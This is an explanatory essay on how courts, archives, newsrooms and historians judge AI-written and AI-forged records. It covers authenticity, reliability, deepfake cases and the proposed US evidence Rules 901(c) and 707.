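# AI-generated records as historical evidence: how courts, archives and newsrooms will judge them

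## What makes a record evidence, and where AI enters

A record is a document, recording or dataset that a person or organisation makes or receives in the course of some activity and keeps as evidence of it. Council minutes, invoices, medical notes and body-camera footage are all records. Courts use records to settle disputes, journalists use them to report events, and archivists keep them so that historians and others can still find out what happened once the witnesses have died. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, complicates the use of records as evidence. Many organisations now use it openly to write their ordinary records, and forgers can use it to fabricate others. Because people know this, someone embarrassed by a genuine recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake.

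People had to decide how far to trust written accounts long before computers. *Reliability and Authenticity*, a 1995 article by the archival scholar Luciana Duranti, describes two early medieval approaches. Under Roman practice, a notary or public officer wrote down an obligation, the parties signed it with a name or a cross, and the writer countersigned. Under Frankish practice, the parties made their bargain aloud before witnesses and used an object, such as a piece of wood, to represent it. If anyone later needed proof, they recounted the bargain to a royal judge, who wrote up the proceedings and added a seal. Seventeenth-century scholars turned the study of such documents into diplomatics, a discipline that tests whether charters and deeds are authentic and legally valid. Nineteenth-century historians then used its methods to judge medieval records as sources, according to Duranti and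 Thibodeau (2001).

### Authenticity and reliability

A record is authentic when it is what it purports to be, meaning that the named author made it at the stated time and no one has tampered with it since. It is reliable to the degree that a reader can trust its content as a statement of fact. Duranti's example is a certificate of citizenship that an official can treat as equivalent to the fact that the person named is a citizen.

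On her account, two things make a record reliable, and both are settled when it is made. The first is completeness of form, above all a date and a signature, which ties a responsible person to the content. The second is control over the procedure, such as rules about who may write what and where the copies go. She compares two memos from a manager to an employee. The manager signs one and sends it through the records office, but emails the other directly, with no copy to anyone and no acknowledgement. Both are originals and both may be authentic, but the employee can safely act on the signed memo and should verify the email. Courts also weigh them differently. Sealing or time-stamping the email afterwards would help show that nobody had altered it, but not that what the manager typed was true.

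Duranti concludes that "authentic, unreliable records are of no use to present and future users." This is true for anyone who needs a record to prove the events it describes. But it goes a little far, because a historian can learn a good deal from an authentic document full of lies, including what its author wanted people to believe.

A record has integrity if it is complete and has not been altered since a given moment. The InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008), from an international collaboration on preserving digital records, treats integrity as one component of authenticity, alongside identity (who made the record, when, and in what connection). Provenance is a record's origin and the history of who has held and changed it. Provenance alone can expose a fake. The George W. Bush Presidential Library gives the example of a typed document whose supposed date is earlier than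 the invention of the typewriter. A chain of custody is a stricter form of provenance history that documents, in order, the people and systems that held an item and what each did to it.

Professions use "authentic" differently, which causes trouble when, for example, a historian and a lawyer talk to each other. The *authenticity* entry in the Society of American Archivists' online dictionary quotes a scheme in which "historically authentic" documents are those that attest to real events or true information. The entry also says that authenticity alone does not imply reliable content, and archivists generally use the word in that narrower sense.

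### A council meeting, summarised by software

Rumens (2025), in *Trialling artificial intelligence to minute public meetings*, describes how West Berkshire Council in England tried a tool called Minute for its planning committees. The software transcribes the meeting video and marks who spoke when. It then uses the agenda to predict where each item begins and drafts minutes to match. A council officer corrects the draft before publishing it.

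Suppose a committee using such a tool votes to defer an application until a traffic survey arrives, but the draft says the committee approved it. The file on the council's server is exactly what the software produced, and the logs record every copy. It is an authentic record of the software's output, with its integrity and chain of custody intact, but it is wrong about what the committee decided. If the officer corrects the sentence, the text becomes more reliable, but anyone who later offers it as the software's unedited output is offering an inauthentic record. Whether a document is authentic depends on what it is claimed to be.

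Actual transcripts contain smaller slips of this kind. Red Tape Recordings, a website that publishes machine transcripts of public meetings, has one of a city council session in Fairmont, Minnesota, in which the chair offers to "entertain emotion to close the meeting." Any reader can correct this to "a motion." But the transcript also gives the legal ground for closing the session as subdivision 3D of a state statute and, about a minute later, as subdivision 3B, and a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone which the chair read out. The city's audio could settle this, and the site links to it under a notice that the transcript may include plausible sentences nobody spoke.

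Omissions are harder to spot than wrong words. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of a 25-second animation in which a car hits a pedestrian, and of a near-identical version. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The researchers also found that when people read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of what they had watched shifted towards the text. So a councillor who has read the recap is no longer a fully independent check on it, and a recording is a better one. After a Vancouver councillor queried the minutes of a February 2026 meeting, Leckovic (2026) told the council in *Review of February 24, 2026 Council Meetings Minutes* that city staff had checked the video and confirmed that the minutes were accurate.

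### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with a matching string. A clerk can compute the hash of a recording on the night of the meeting, store the hash somewhere safe, and compute it again from the recording in ten years. If the two strings match, the recording has kept its integrity since that night. The match doesn't show who made the recording or what happened to it before the clerk ran the program. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean fraud, because converting a video to a newer format also changes the hash, even if the picture looks identical.

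A digital signature links a file to a signer, who holds two mathematically related keys, one private and one public. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular file. Connecting the key to a named person or office takes further evidence, because keys can be lost or stolen. A summary that contains mistakes can still have a valid signature. Signatures also underlie most provenance metadata, which is attached to a file and records its origin and edits. The best-known format is the C2PA standard's Content Credentials.

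### Three cases

The most common case is the AI-written record, which someone openly produces with AI in ordinary work, such as a transcript, summary or drafted report. Many come from AI notetakers, which use speech recognition and language models to record, transcribe and summarise conversations (Bussewitz, 2026, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*). More than 400 people in 22 councils tested one such notetaker, Minute, in a 2025 pilot, at a running cost of about 50 pence per meeting, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*.

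The pressing doubt about records like these is whether they are reliable, and the usual remedy is to have a person take responsibility for the text. The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) tells agencies not to circulate automated notes as minutes until a person has checked them. The Florida League of Cities (2025) advises cities to label AI transcripts and to note when staff have reviewed them. Formal approval is a further check. One council's minutes from January 2026, on opengovernment.network's *Minutes* (2026) page, show members correcting "date" to "data" in an earlier minute before the mayor signed the set as a correct record.

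A record's provenance can be unclear even when nobody intends to deceive. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules on data centres and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for his city. The council passed the result unanimously, and one member praised whoever had put it together. The ordinance is authentic because the council adopted it. ChatGPT's role became public when reporters obtained the manager's chat logs through a public records request, according to *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026). Such logs are paradata, which document the process that produced a record, including the tools, settings and people involved.

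AI forgery raises the question of authenticity. Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that generative AI has produced or altered, and a deepfake is realistic synthetic media that presents something false as genuine. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) recounts a case from a high school in suburban Maryland. In December 2023 a recording spread online in which the principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received death threats, went on forced leave, and denied through his union representative that the voice was his. The recording had spread through an email, which investigators traced months later to a server connected with the school's athletic director. The school was not renewing his contract because of problems with his work. Forensic experts also found traces of AI in the audio.

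A guilty principal could have issued the same denial. This is the remaining case, in which someone challenges a genuine record as fake, and *The GPTJudge* (Grossman, Grimm and colleagues, 2023) also discusses it. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains from such a false challenge because everybody knows that fakes exist.

Lawyers often work with two categories instead of three. Grossman and Grimm call AI evidence "acknowledged" when both sides accept that an AI system produced it, and "unacknowledged" when one party presents an item as authentic and the other calls it a deepfake. The National Center for State Courts gives American judges the same two categories in *AI-generated evidence*. This division suits a courtroom because a judge facing a disputed recording does not yet know whether the recording is forged or the challenge to it is false. For other purposes, forgeries and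 false challenges need to be separated, because a measure against one can help the other succeed. A newsroom that doubts audio more readily will publish fewer fakes but will also drop more genuine recordings whose subjects deny them.

### What a court, an archivist, a journalist and a historian decide

A court decides whether to consider an item at all, which is admissibility, and how much the item counts, which is weight. The judge rules on admissibility. In American federal courts, the party offering the item, called the proponent, generally has to show only enough for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the proponent says it is. The opponent can object on other grounds, such as hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. The jury decides weight, or the judge does if there is no jury. A civil claim must be more likely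 than not, and guilt in a criminal case must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, but these standards apply to the whole case, not to each record. A court might therefore admit the faulty council summary but give it almost no weight after hearing the audio.

Courts also have to reach decisions on a timetable, using the evidence the parties can afford. The National Center for State Courts warns in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that if every disputed voicemail or screenshot needed a forensic study, cases could take much longer and people without money for experts would be at a disadvantage.

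An archivist decides whether to take a record in and keep it, often years after its creation and long before anyone knows which dispute it will matter to. There is no burden of proof. Archivists usually presume a record is authentic when it comes from an organisation's regular practice and they see no sign of tampering. They look more closely when something seems out of place, such as an ink or a phrase from the wrong decade. They do not vouch for the content, so a ministry's false casualty report belongs in the archive because the ministry issued it.

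Journalists commonly decide within hours whether to publish, and they have to judge a record's authenticity and truth together. Each newsroom sets its own standard of certainty. The Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) describes most newsroom policies on AI as too abstract to guide daily work. Based on tests of four chatbots on local government meetings, it recommends using long AI summaries only for background research and having people check every fact before publication. Unlike a jury returning a verdict, a journalist can also hedge in print, attribute a recording to whoever supplied it, or run a correction later.

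Historians judge a record last and have no deadline. They decide how far it supports a particular account of the past, given whatever else survives, and can revise that judgment when new material turns up. They look for the account that best explains all the evidence, including forgeries, which are good evidence about the forger. But they can only compare what other people kept. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) advises companies to delete the underlying AI material once the board has approved its minutes. A historian of a company that followed this advice would have the approved minutes but no AI transcript to compare them with. The State Records Office of Western Australia, by contrast, treats everything that state bodies create with AI as records under its retention rules.

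There are six competing views on whether and how records can keep serving as evidence under these conditions. Some lawyers think existing court rules are enough, and others want new rules for AI evidence. Many archivists base their trust in a record on who has kept it, while the developers of provenance standards would attach signed proof of origin to the file itself. Others would rely on corroboration across many sources more than on any single record, and the most pessimistic expect records to lose their power to settle disputes. Much of the disagreement is about factual questions: whether people or software can tell synthetic records from genuine ones, whether provenance data will last for decades, whether AI-written records are accurate enough to rely on, and whether anyone will keep the genuine records and be able to find them among the synthetic ones.

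## The view that existing court rules are enough

Lawyers who would leave the rules of evidence unchanged regard a deepfake as one more forgery, cheaper to make than earlier ones but open to the same challenge. Parties brought courts forged signatures, spliced tapes and retouched photographs long before generative AI existed. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, have never had a separate rule for each technique. They contain a general test of authenticity that a judge can apply to a handwritten will or a phone video.

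The most influential support for this view comes from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. After three years of work on AI evidence, the committee decided in May 2026 that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted, at least for now. Its chair, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that courts have dealt with few possible deepfakes despite extensive commentary, and that federal judges report hardly any. The committee is keeping a draft Rule 901(c) ready in case it changes its mind.

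### What Rule 901 requires

The reasonable-jury test comes from Rule 901(a), which requires a proponent to offer evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity. If a jury could find the item more likely than not genuine, the judge admits it, and the jury decides whether it is genuine after hearing the opponent. A judge may therefore have to admit a recording that she thinks is probably fake. Hruska (2026) notes that the proponent's burden is not high under Iowa's counterpart of the federal rule.

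The judge decides most other questions of admissibility. When a party objects that an expert's method is unreliable, for example, the judge must be persuaded that the method is more likely than not sound. The argument for leaving authenticity to the jury is that the outcome of a trial can depend on it. If a video is the only proof of an assault, a judge who excludes it because she doubts its authenticity has more or less decided the case.

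Rule 901(b) gives an open-ended list of ways to meet the test. A witness with knowledge can vouch for the item, as when a council officer who sat through a meeting confirms that a recording is of that meeting. Someone familiar with a voice can identify it. An expert or the jury can compare the item with a specimen already shown to be genuine. The proponent can also point to distinctive characteristics, such as the item's contents, appearance or internal patterns, taken together with the circumstances. For a public record, the proponent need only show that it comes from the office that keeps such records. For a machine's output, the proponent can describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result. A shop can use this method to authenticate security footage that nobody watched live. The list also covers documents at least 20 years old.

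Under Rule 902, some items, including newspapers and sealed public documents, need no witness to authenticate them. The rule also lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of a file matches the original, usually by comparing hashes.

Generative AI has made some of these methods less reliable. In the Maryland school case, a colleague who knew the principal's voice could honestly have identified it in the recording, and that would normally have satisfied Rule 901. Defenders of the rule would answer that the identification only gets the recording in front of the jury, and that the principal could then have shown jurors the email trail and the traces of AI in the audio. This answer depends on the party challenging the recording having such evidence and on jurors weighing it well. Whether people can tell synthetic audio from real is a factual question that the rule leaves open.

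### *State v. Amyda*

The Iowa Supreme Court applied the ordinary test to an alleged deepfake in *State v. Amyda*, decided on October 9, 2026. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that a woman received a video that showed someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, as well as a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant, Max Amyda. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's digital history.

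Amyda argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how someone had made the recording. No such witness was available, because the victim had been asleep. He also relied on the best-evidence rule. Under Iowa's version, courts generally accept a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic, and his lawyer said that modern AI raised one. The trial court admitted the video, and a jury convicted him of third-degree sexual abuse.

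The Supreme Court affirmed unanimously, holding that a proponent can authenticate a recording through circumstantial evidence. The victim's detailed identification was enough to support a finding that the video showed what the prosecution said. On the best-evidence point, the lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that convincing fabrications are a growing risk but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about this file. Justice Edward Mansfield, who wrote the opinion, also attends the federal committee's meetings as a liaison from its parent body.

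*Amyda* is a good case for the existing rules because a stricter one could have done real harm. In 1974, a federal appeals court set out a "particularized technical" test that covers such matters as the recording device and the operator's competence. Iowa's Supreme Court declined to adopt the test in 1978, and the Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) refused to apply it in *State v. Talley*, before *Amyda*. The prosecution in *Amyda* would have had great difficulty meeting the test because it had neither the recording device nor its operator. People who record abuse rarely hand over their phones, so a rule that required a file's full history would mostly protect them.

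The victim's identification showed that whoever made the video knew what her bedroom, her clothes and her body looked like, and what was on the defendant's hand. Few strangers could have put all of that into a fake, but someone close to both of them might have been able to, given enough photographs, and a former partner or flatmate might also have a motive. Her identification is therefore weaker evidence that the video is genuine than it would have been before generative AI, but a jury can still reasonably infer that it is when nobody has pointed to a likely forger or to a flaw in the video.

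The low bar still excludes some evidence. In *State v. Manning* (2025), according to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, a police officer's testimony was not enough on its own to authenticate a copy, made with a body camera, of footage that had since been lost. The victim's later testimony was enough, but only up to the moment the victim hit the ground for the second time.

New York's highest court went further in *Matter of M.S.*, decided on February 17, 2026. A family court had found that a mother failed to protect her daughter from abuse, relying largely on recordings from a hacked security camera. The first appeals court upheld the finding and said that doubts about the recordings affected only their weight. According to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission*, the Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three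 and held the recordings inadmissible under a standard for video evidence it set in 1999. The majority cited the bizarre way the clips came to light and the long gap between their creation and recovery. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* adds that the majority no longer thought it enough for a clip to show the filmed location accurately. The majority said the spread of deepfakes had made it more suspect to rely on matching such details to a witness's own observations.

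Supporters of the existing rules can claim this decision too, since the judges tightened an existing standard in response to a new danger without waiting for anyone to rewrite it. But the decision also shows how much the result depends on the court. Both courts knew about deepfakes, and both had recordings of unclear origin that a witness had matched to familiar details. The Iowa judges all found such matching sufficient, while four of seven in New York did not. The cases can be reconciled, because a woman's recognition of her own body and of a particular tattoo is stronger evidence than a witness's confirmation that a video shows a room correctly. Even so, a lawyer with a video of unknown origin would struggle to predict the next court's ruling from these two decisions.

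### Claims that genuine evidence is fake

Courts can also stop lawyers from exploiting the liar's dividend. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or prejudice the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers say in argument. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured." Furman cites both cases as evidence that judges can already deal with the suggestion that nobody can believe anything they see.

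These powers apply to what lawyers say and show in court. Limiting counsel's arguments or excluding a demonstration will not change the mind of a juror who arrives already convinced that any video could be fake. Whether many jurors think this way is an empirical question that neither decision settles.

### What judges report

The committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to survey judges to find out whether there was a problem to solve. The Center invited every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and the judges of two specialised courts, to respond between January 15 and 30, 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published the results in the papers for its May meeting. Of the 931 judges who replied (a 45% response rate), 914 said that no litigant had ever challenged a video, photograph or audio item before them as a deepfake,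 and 15 said that someone had.

Ten of the 15 had met one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had met two, and four had met three or four. That makes between 24 and 28 challenges in two years. Even this may be too high. When the researchers looked up the cases, they could trace only four. One was an argument about a zoomed-in clip and involved no fabrication. In another, the court never reached the merits because the challenger had filed an expert report too late. The docket for the third showed no sign of a dispute. The fourth, *United States v. Hernandez*, did involve false evidence, but no court had ruled on its authenticity. So the survey found no reasoned decision on whether a piece of federal evidence was a deepfake.

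The judges disagreed about whether to change the rules:

| | Judges who answered | In favour of amending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not met a deepfake challenge | 889 | 487 | 55% |
| Had met a deepfake challenge | 15 | 5 | 33% |

Only 15 of the judges had handled a real challenge, too few to show that judges become less keen on new rules once they have done so and found that the existing ones work. If three of the 15 had answered differently, the share in favour would have been 53%, about the same as among the other judges. The larger group's answer is more reliable, and it counts against the view that existing rules are enough, because a majority of the judges who apply those rules would amend them. However, the judges in this group had never faced such a challenge and were predicting what they would need.

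The answers to another survey question do more to weaken the case for keeping the existing rules. The researchers asked whether the challenger had to make some initial showing before the judge would look further into a claim of fakery. Of the judges who had never handled such a challenge, 82% said they would require a showing. Of the 17 who answered about challenges they had handled, including two who had skipped the opening question, eight had required one and nine had not. Judges also differed on what counted as a showing. Some wanted only a reasonable argument, some wanted minimal evidence, and two wanted an expert. A bare allegation may therefore be enough to start an inquiry in some courtrooms, while in others the challenger must first hire an expert. *Amyda* gives Iowa's courts guidance on this point, but it does not bind federal judges.

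The questions also covered only images, video and audio, so a judge would not have reported a forged email or invoice. They went only to federal judges, although state courts hear most American cases, including the family disputes in which people tend to bring their own recordings.

### Fakes that nobody challenges

More fundamentally, a survey of challenges can count only the fakes that somebody suspected. *Hernandez*, in the Western District of Texas, shows how far a case can proceed before anyone suspects a fake. An informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, which the government used to obtain an indictment against an innocent person. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss that case without explaining why. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court only at the sentencing hearing on January 21, 2026, by which time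 nobody disputed that the evidence was false. The Federal Judicial Center's account does not describe how the informant produced the evidence, and nothing in the account shows that AI was involved.

Rule 901 could not have helped the person who was indicted. Federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not apply before a grand jury, so no judge tested the material at that stage. A judge might have tested it at trial, but the case ended before then. Prosecutors decide whom to charge, and parties decide whether to settle or plead guilty, largely on evidence that no judge has examined. Any harm a fake does at those points does not appear in case law about admissibility.

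Canadian lawyers make a similar argument about their own courts. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, reports that Canada has no published civil ruling on the attempted use of a deepfake, and that the few criminal cases mostly involve a defendant who calls credible evidence fabricated. The litigator Emily Hazlett told Mach that this should not give anyone "false comfort," because a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects. Another litigator, Kelly Friedman, criticised the Canada Evidence Act, which presumes that electronic evidence is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. A working phone stores a fake as faithfully as a genuine recording, so proof that the phone worked is evidence that the file has not changed since it arrived there, but of very little else. The Act also requires enough evidence to support a finding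 that the document is what it purports to be, which is close to the American test and about as easy to meet.

Civil courts in England and Wales are even more trusting. Their procedure rules treat a party that receives a document from the other side as admitting its authenticity, unless that party serves notice requiring proof at trial. This saves a great deal of money in ordinary cases, where nobody doubts the documents, but it also means that courts accept a forgery untested if it arouses no suspicion.

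Sometimes the judge becomes suspicious. In 2025 a California trial court dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* over screenshots, audio and video testimony it suspected were AI-generated, partly because the people in the videos showed so little expression in their voices and faces. A 2026 appeals opinion published by FindLaw describes the case as apparently one of the first times a trial court had confronted deepfake video. The court needed no new rule to act, but it relied on visible flaws. Mach reports that Hazlett worries about what will happen once the technology no longer leaves any.

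This means that the small number of reported challenges doesn't show that deepfakes in court are rare. It does less to show that an amendment would help. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would also apply only when an opponent produced evidence of fabrication, so a fake that nobody suspected would still pass. A court could catch it only by making proponents prove the authenticity of every recording, whether or not anyone objected, which the committee rejects. That burden would fall on everyone with genuine evidence, and most heavily on people like the victim in *Amyda*, who had a file but no way to trace it.

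### Truth, and time

The existing rules are less complete on whether an openly AI-written record is correct than on whether an item is authentic. A machine-made summary of a meeting can be authenticated as the software's product if a witness explains how the software works or a qualified person certifies its output under Rule 902. The other side can still object that the content is unreliable. If an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 requires the judge to examine whether the method is sound. But Furman concedes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, for instance through an employee who ran a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. The hearsay rule probably does not fill the gap either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee has drafted a Rule 707 for such output but has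 put that on hold too. For the council summary, the practical safeguard is that the other side can play the audio or call someone who was in the room.

That safeguard weakens with time, and so does the kind of proof that succeeded in *Amyda*. The court admitted the video because a living woman could identify the bedroom as hers. An archive that receives the same file in 2070 will have no device, no digital history and probably no witness. The trial transcript may then be the best evidence that the video is genuine, if someone has kept it with the file.

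## The view that courts need new rules for AI evidence

Lawyers who want new rules see two gaps in the present ones. First, Rule 901 can let AI-generated evidence passed off as genuine reach the jury even when the judge thinks it is probably fake. Second, a party can offer output that it acknowledges came from AI, such as a face match, without an expert to vouch for the program.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering AI since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review. The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for fakes and Rule 707 for evidence openly presented as AI output, but neither rule is in force.

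### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The draft has two steps, which Furman sets out in his May 2026 report. First, a party who says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must "present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication." This applies the ordinary Rule 901 standard to the party challenging the item instead of the party offering it. The challenger must do more than call the item a deepfake, but need not convince the judge that it is fake. The evidence only has to be enough for a reasonable person to find that it is.

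If the opponent manages this, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. If the proponent succeeds, the judge admits the item, though the jury may still decide that it is fake. Otherwise, the jury never sees it.

The higher standard would change the result for a fairly narrow range of evidence. Suppose a judge puts the chance that a recording is genuine at 35%, but accepts that a reasonable jury could put it above 50%. Under the current rule, she has to admit the recording. Under the draft, she would exclude it if the opponent had completed the first step. Under either rule, she would admit the recording if she put the chance at 60%, and exclude it if no reasonable jury could find it genuine.

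The committee's explanatory note adds that the usual authentication methods would no longer be enough at the second step. A witness who knows a voice may sincerely mistake a clone for the real thing, so such testimony would not ordinarily show that a recording is more likely than not genuine. By the same reasoning, age alone could not authenticate a document, although Rule 901 now accepts one that is at least 20 years old, does not look suspicious and was found where it would be expected. The draft also covers newspapers and other items that normally need no authenticating witness. The challenger would have to notify the other side before trial unless the judge excused the lack of notice.

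### A disputed voicemail

Suppose a warehouse worker sues her employer, saying it dismissed her for reporting a faulty forklift. Her main evidence is an audio file. She says it is a voicemail in which her manager threatens to sack her if she reports the fault, and that she copied it from a phone she has since replaced. The manager says he left no such message.

Under the present rule, the judge can admit the file if the worker testifies that she recognises the manager's voice and remembers the evening the message arrived. The manager can then tell the jury that the file is fake and present any proof he has, and the jury decides whom to believe.

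Under the draft, the manager would first need evidence of fabrication. Suppose the phone company's records show no call to the worker from any of his numbers that evening, and a colleague testifies that she once showed him a voice-cloning app. A reasonable jury could infer that she made the file, so she would have to persuade the judge that it is genuine. Recognizing the manager's voice would not normally be enough. She might find a friend who heard the message on the old phone that night, or a text the manager sent the next morning mentioning it. Without such evidence, the judge would probably exclude the recording, and she might lose the case.

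The right outcome is less clear if the manager has only his own sworn denial. Testimony is evidence, and a jury that believed him would have to conclude that somebody had faked the message. The committee's note rules out a "broad claim" of fakery, but it does not settle whether a specific denial under oath would count. Accepting such a denial would let anyone willing to lie force an opponent to prove that a genuine recording is genuine, but rejecting it would mean the new rule gave no help to an innocent manager who cannot afford an expert. A rule that avoids both results is hard to word. The draft would at least not have affected *Amyda*, because the defence there offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated the video.

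A higher standard would also tend to favour a large employer over the worker in the example. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that convincing fabrications make a recording's credibility depend more on its history, which favours whoever holds that history. The worker no longer has her phone, while a large employer is more likely to have kept its logs and can more easily pay someone to interpret them.

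### Arguments over the draft

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee as its reporter, told members about two decisions that Rule 901(c) would have changed. In Virginia, a federal court held that a witness's testimony authenticated a video despite a credible claim that it was a deepfake. In New York, an appeals court excluded a video, and the dissent complained that parties offering such evidence would now have to disprove fakery in every case. Under the draft rule, the party offering the video in Virginia would presumably have had to show more, as would the party challenging the video in New York. The rule would therefore protect some recordings, exclude others, and make results more predictable. Of these effects, predictability has the best support in the judges' survey, in which judges who had handled a deepfake claim split almost evenly on whether to require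 an initial showing.

The US Department of Justice opposes the draft. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that courts have dealt with edited and photoshopped evidence for years under the existing rules. She also predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because notice would reveal their trial strategy. Another member said a defence lawyer could then surprise prosecutors at trial with a fake video that incriminates a prosecution witness. She still thought the rule premature, because few such cases have arisen and offering a deepfake as evidence is a crime.

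Capra answered that in her example the draft would protect prosecutors better than the present rules do. That is true on paper, but in practice prosecutors would need evidence of fabrication when they had had the least time to look for it, unless the judge adjourned the trial. The criminal law also does not deter everyone, as the informant in *Hernandez* showed.

The draft is also weak because it covers only generative AI. Capra defended this limit by arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect. But the manager in the voicemail case may have good evidence that the message is false without knowing how the worker made it. If she spliced it together from real recordings, the ordinary low standard would apply, although the harm to him would be the same. The committee wanted outside advice on whether to widen the rule to all AI, but it could even drop the reference to technology altogether.

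### Rule 707: AI output without an expert

Rule 707 addresses reliability. When an expert witness testifies, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The committee is concerned that a party can avoid this check by submitting a computer's output without calling an expert.

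The version published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it in February 2026, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*.

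The committee's members preferred a longer version in May 2026. It covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything machine-generated, and writes the four requirements into the rule. The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice and must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

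Although the rule covers AI evidence offered without an expert, a party would ordinarily need one to satisfy the judge before trial. The party could then present the output to the jury without the expert, so jurors would hear a conclusion that nobody could cross-examine. The note therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

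If a detective runs a security camera still through facial recognition software and reports a match, the judge would, under the redraft, ask whether the training data represented people like the defendant. She would also ask whether anyone had validated the software on images as dark and blurred as this one, whether evaluators independent of the developer had tested it, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the match. If nobody can explain how the software reaches its results, she should usually exclude the match unless an expert can describe the training and show from validation studies that errors are rare.

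All this goes well beyond Rule 901(b)(9), which requires evidence that the process behind a machine's output gives an accurate result. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing that provision. Under the committee's note, it would remain, but satisfying it would not be enough to get AI evidence admitted.

However, many AI-written records would fall outside Rule 707. A person who attended a council meeting and reported that the committee voted to defer an application would be an ordinary witness, not an expert. A program's summary of the same vote is therefore probably not equivalent to expert testimony, so the judge would not have to examine the program's reliability. The rule is designed for conclusions such as face matches and would have little effect on everyday transcripts and minutes.

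### Objections to Rule 707

According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the published draft drew more than 70 written comments, and the committee heard testimony at two hearings in January 2026. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. That argument holds only when an expert presents the analysis.

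Others said there was no problem to solve yet. In a statement for the January 15 hearing, one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied in their comments that parties are already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the witness searched for generative AI, whereas the committee's usual example is facial recognition, an older technology that the police often use. A search of court opinions would also miss AI output that nobody objected to.

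The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free-market causes, shares the rule's aim, but its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the text would increase the amount of unreliable testimony that courts admit. The worry is reasonable, because lawyers could use a rule that sets conditions for AI evidence without an expert as a guide to getting it admitted. It applies less to the redraft, which normally requires an expert and includes a note disclaiming any wish to encourage AI in place of live experts.

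Commentators also disagreed about whether to require an expert. Some wanted one in every case. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could do the same job, or that AI might one day validate itself. The redraft's exception for unusual circumstances is a compromise between these views. Another group wanted Rule 707 to have requirements independent of Rule 702. The difficulty, Furman notes, is that the same software would then be subject to different rules depending on whether an expert testified about it.

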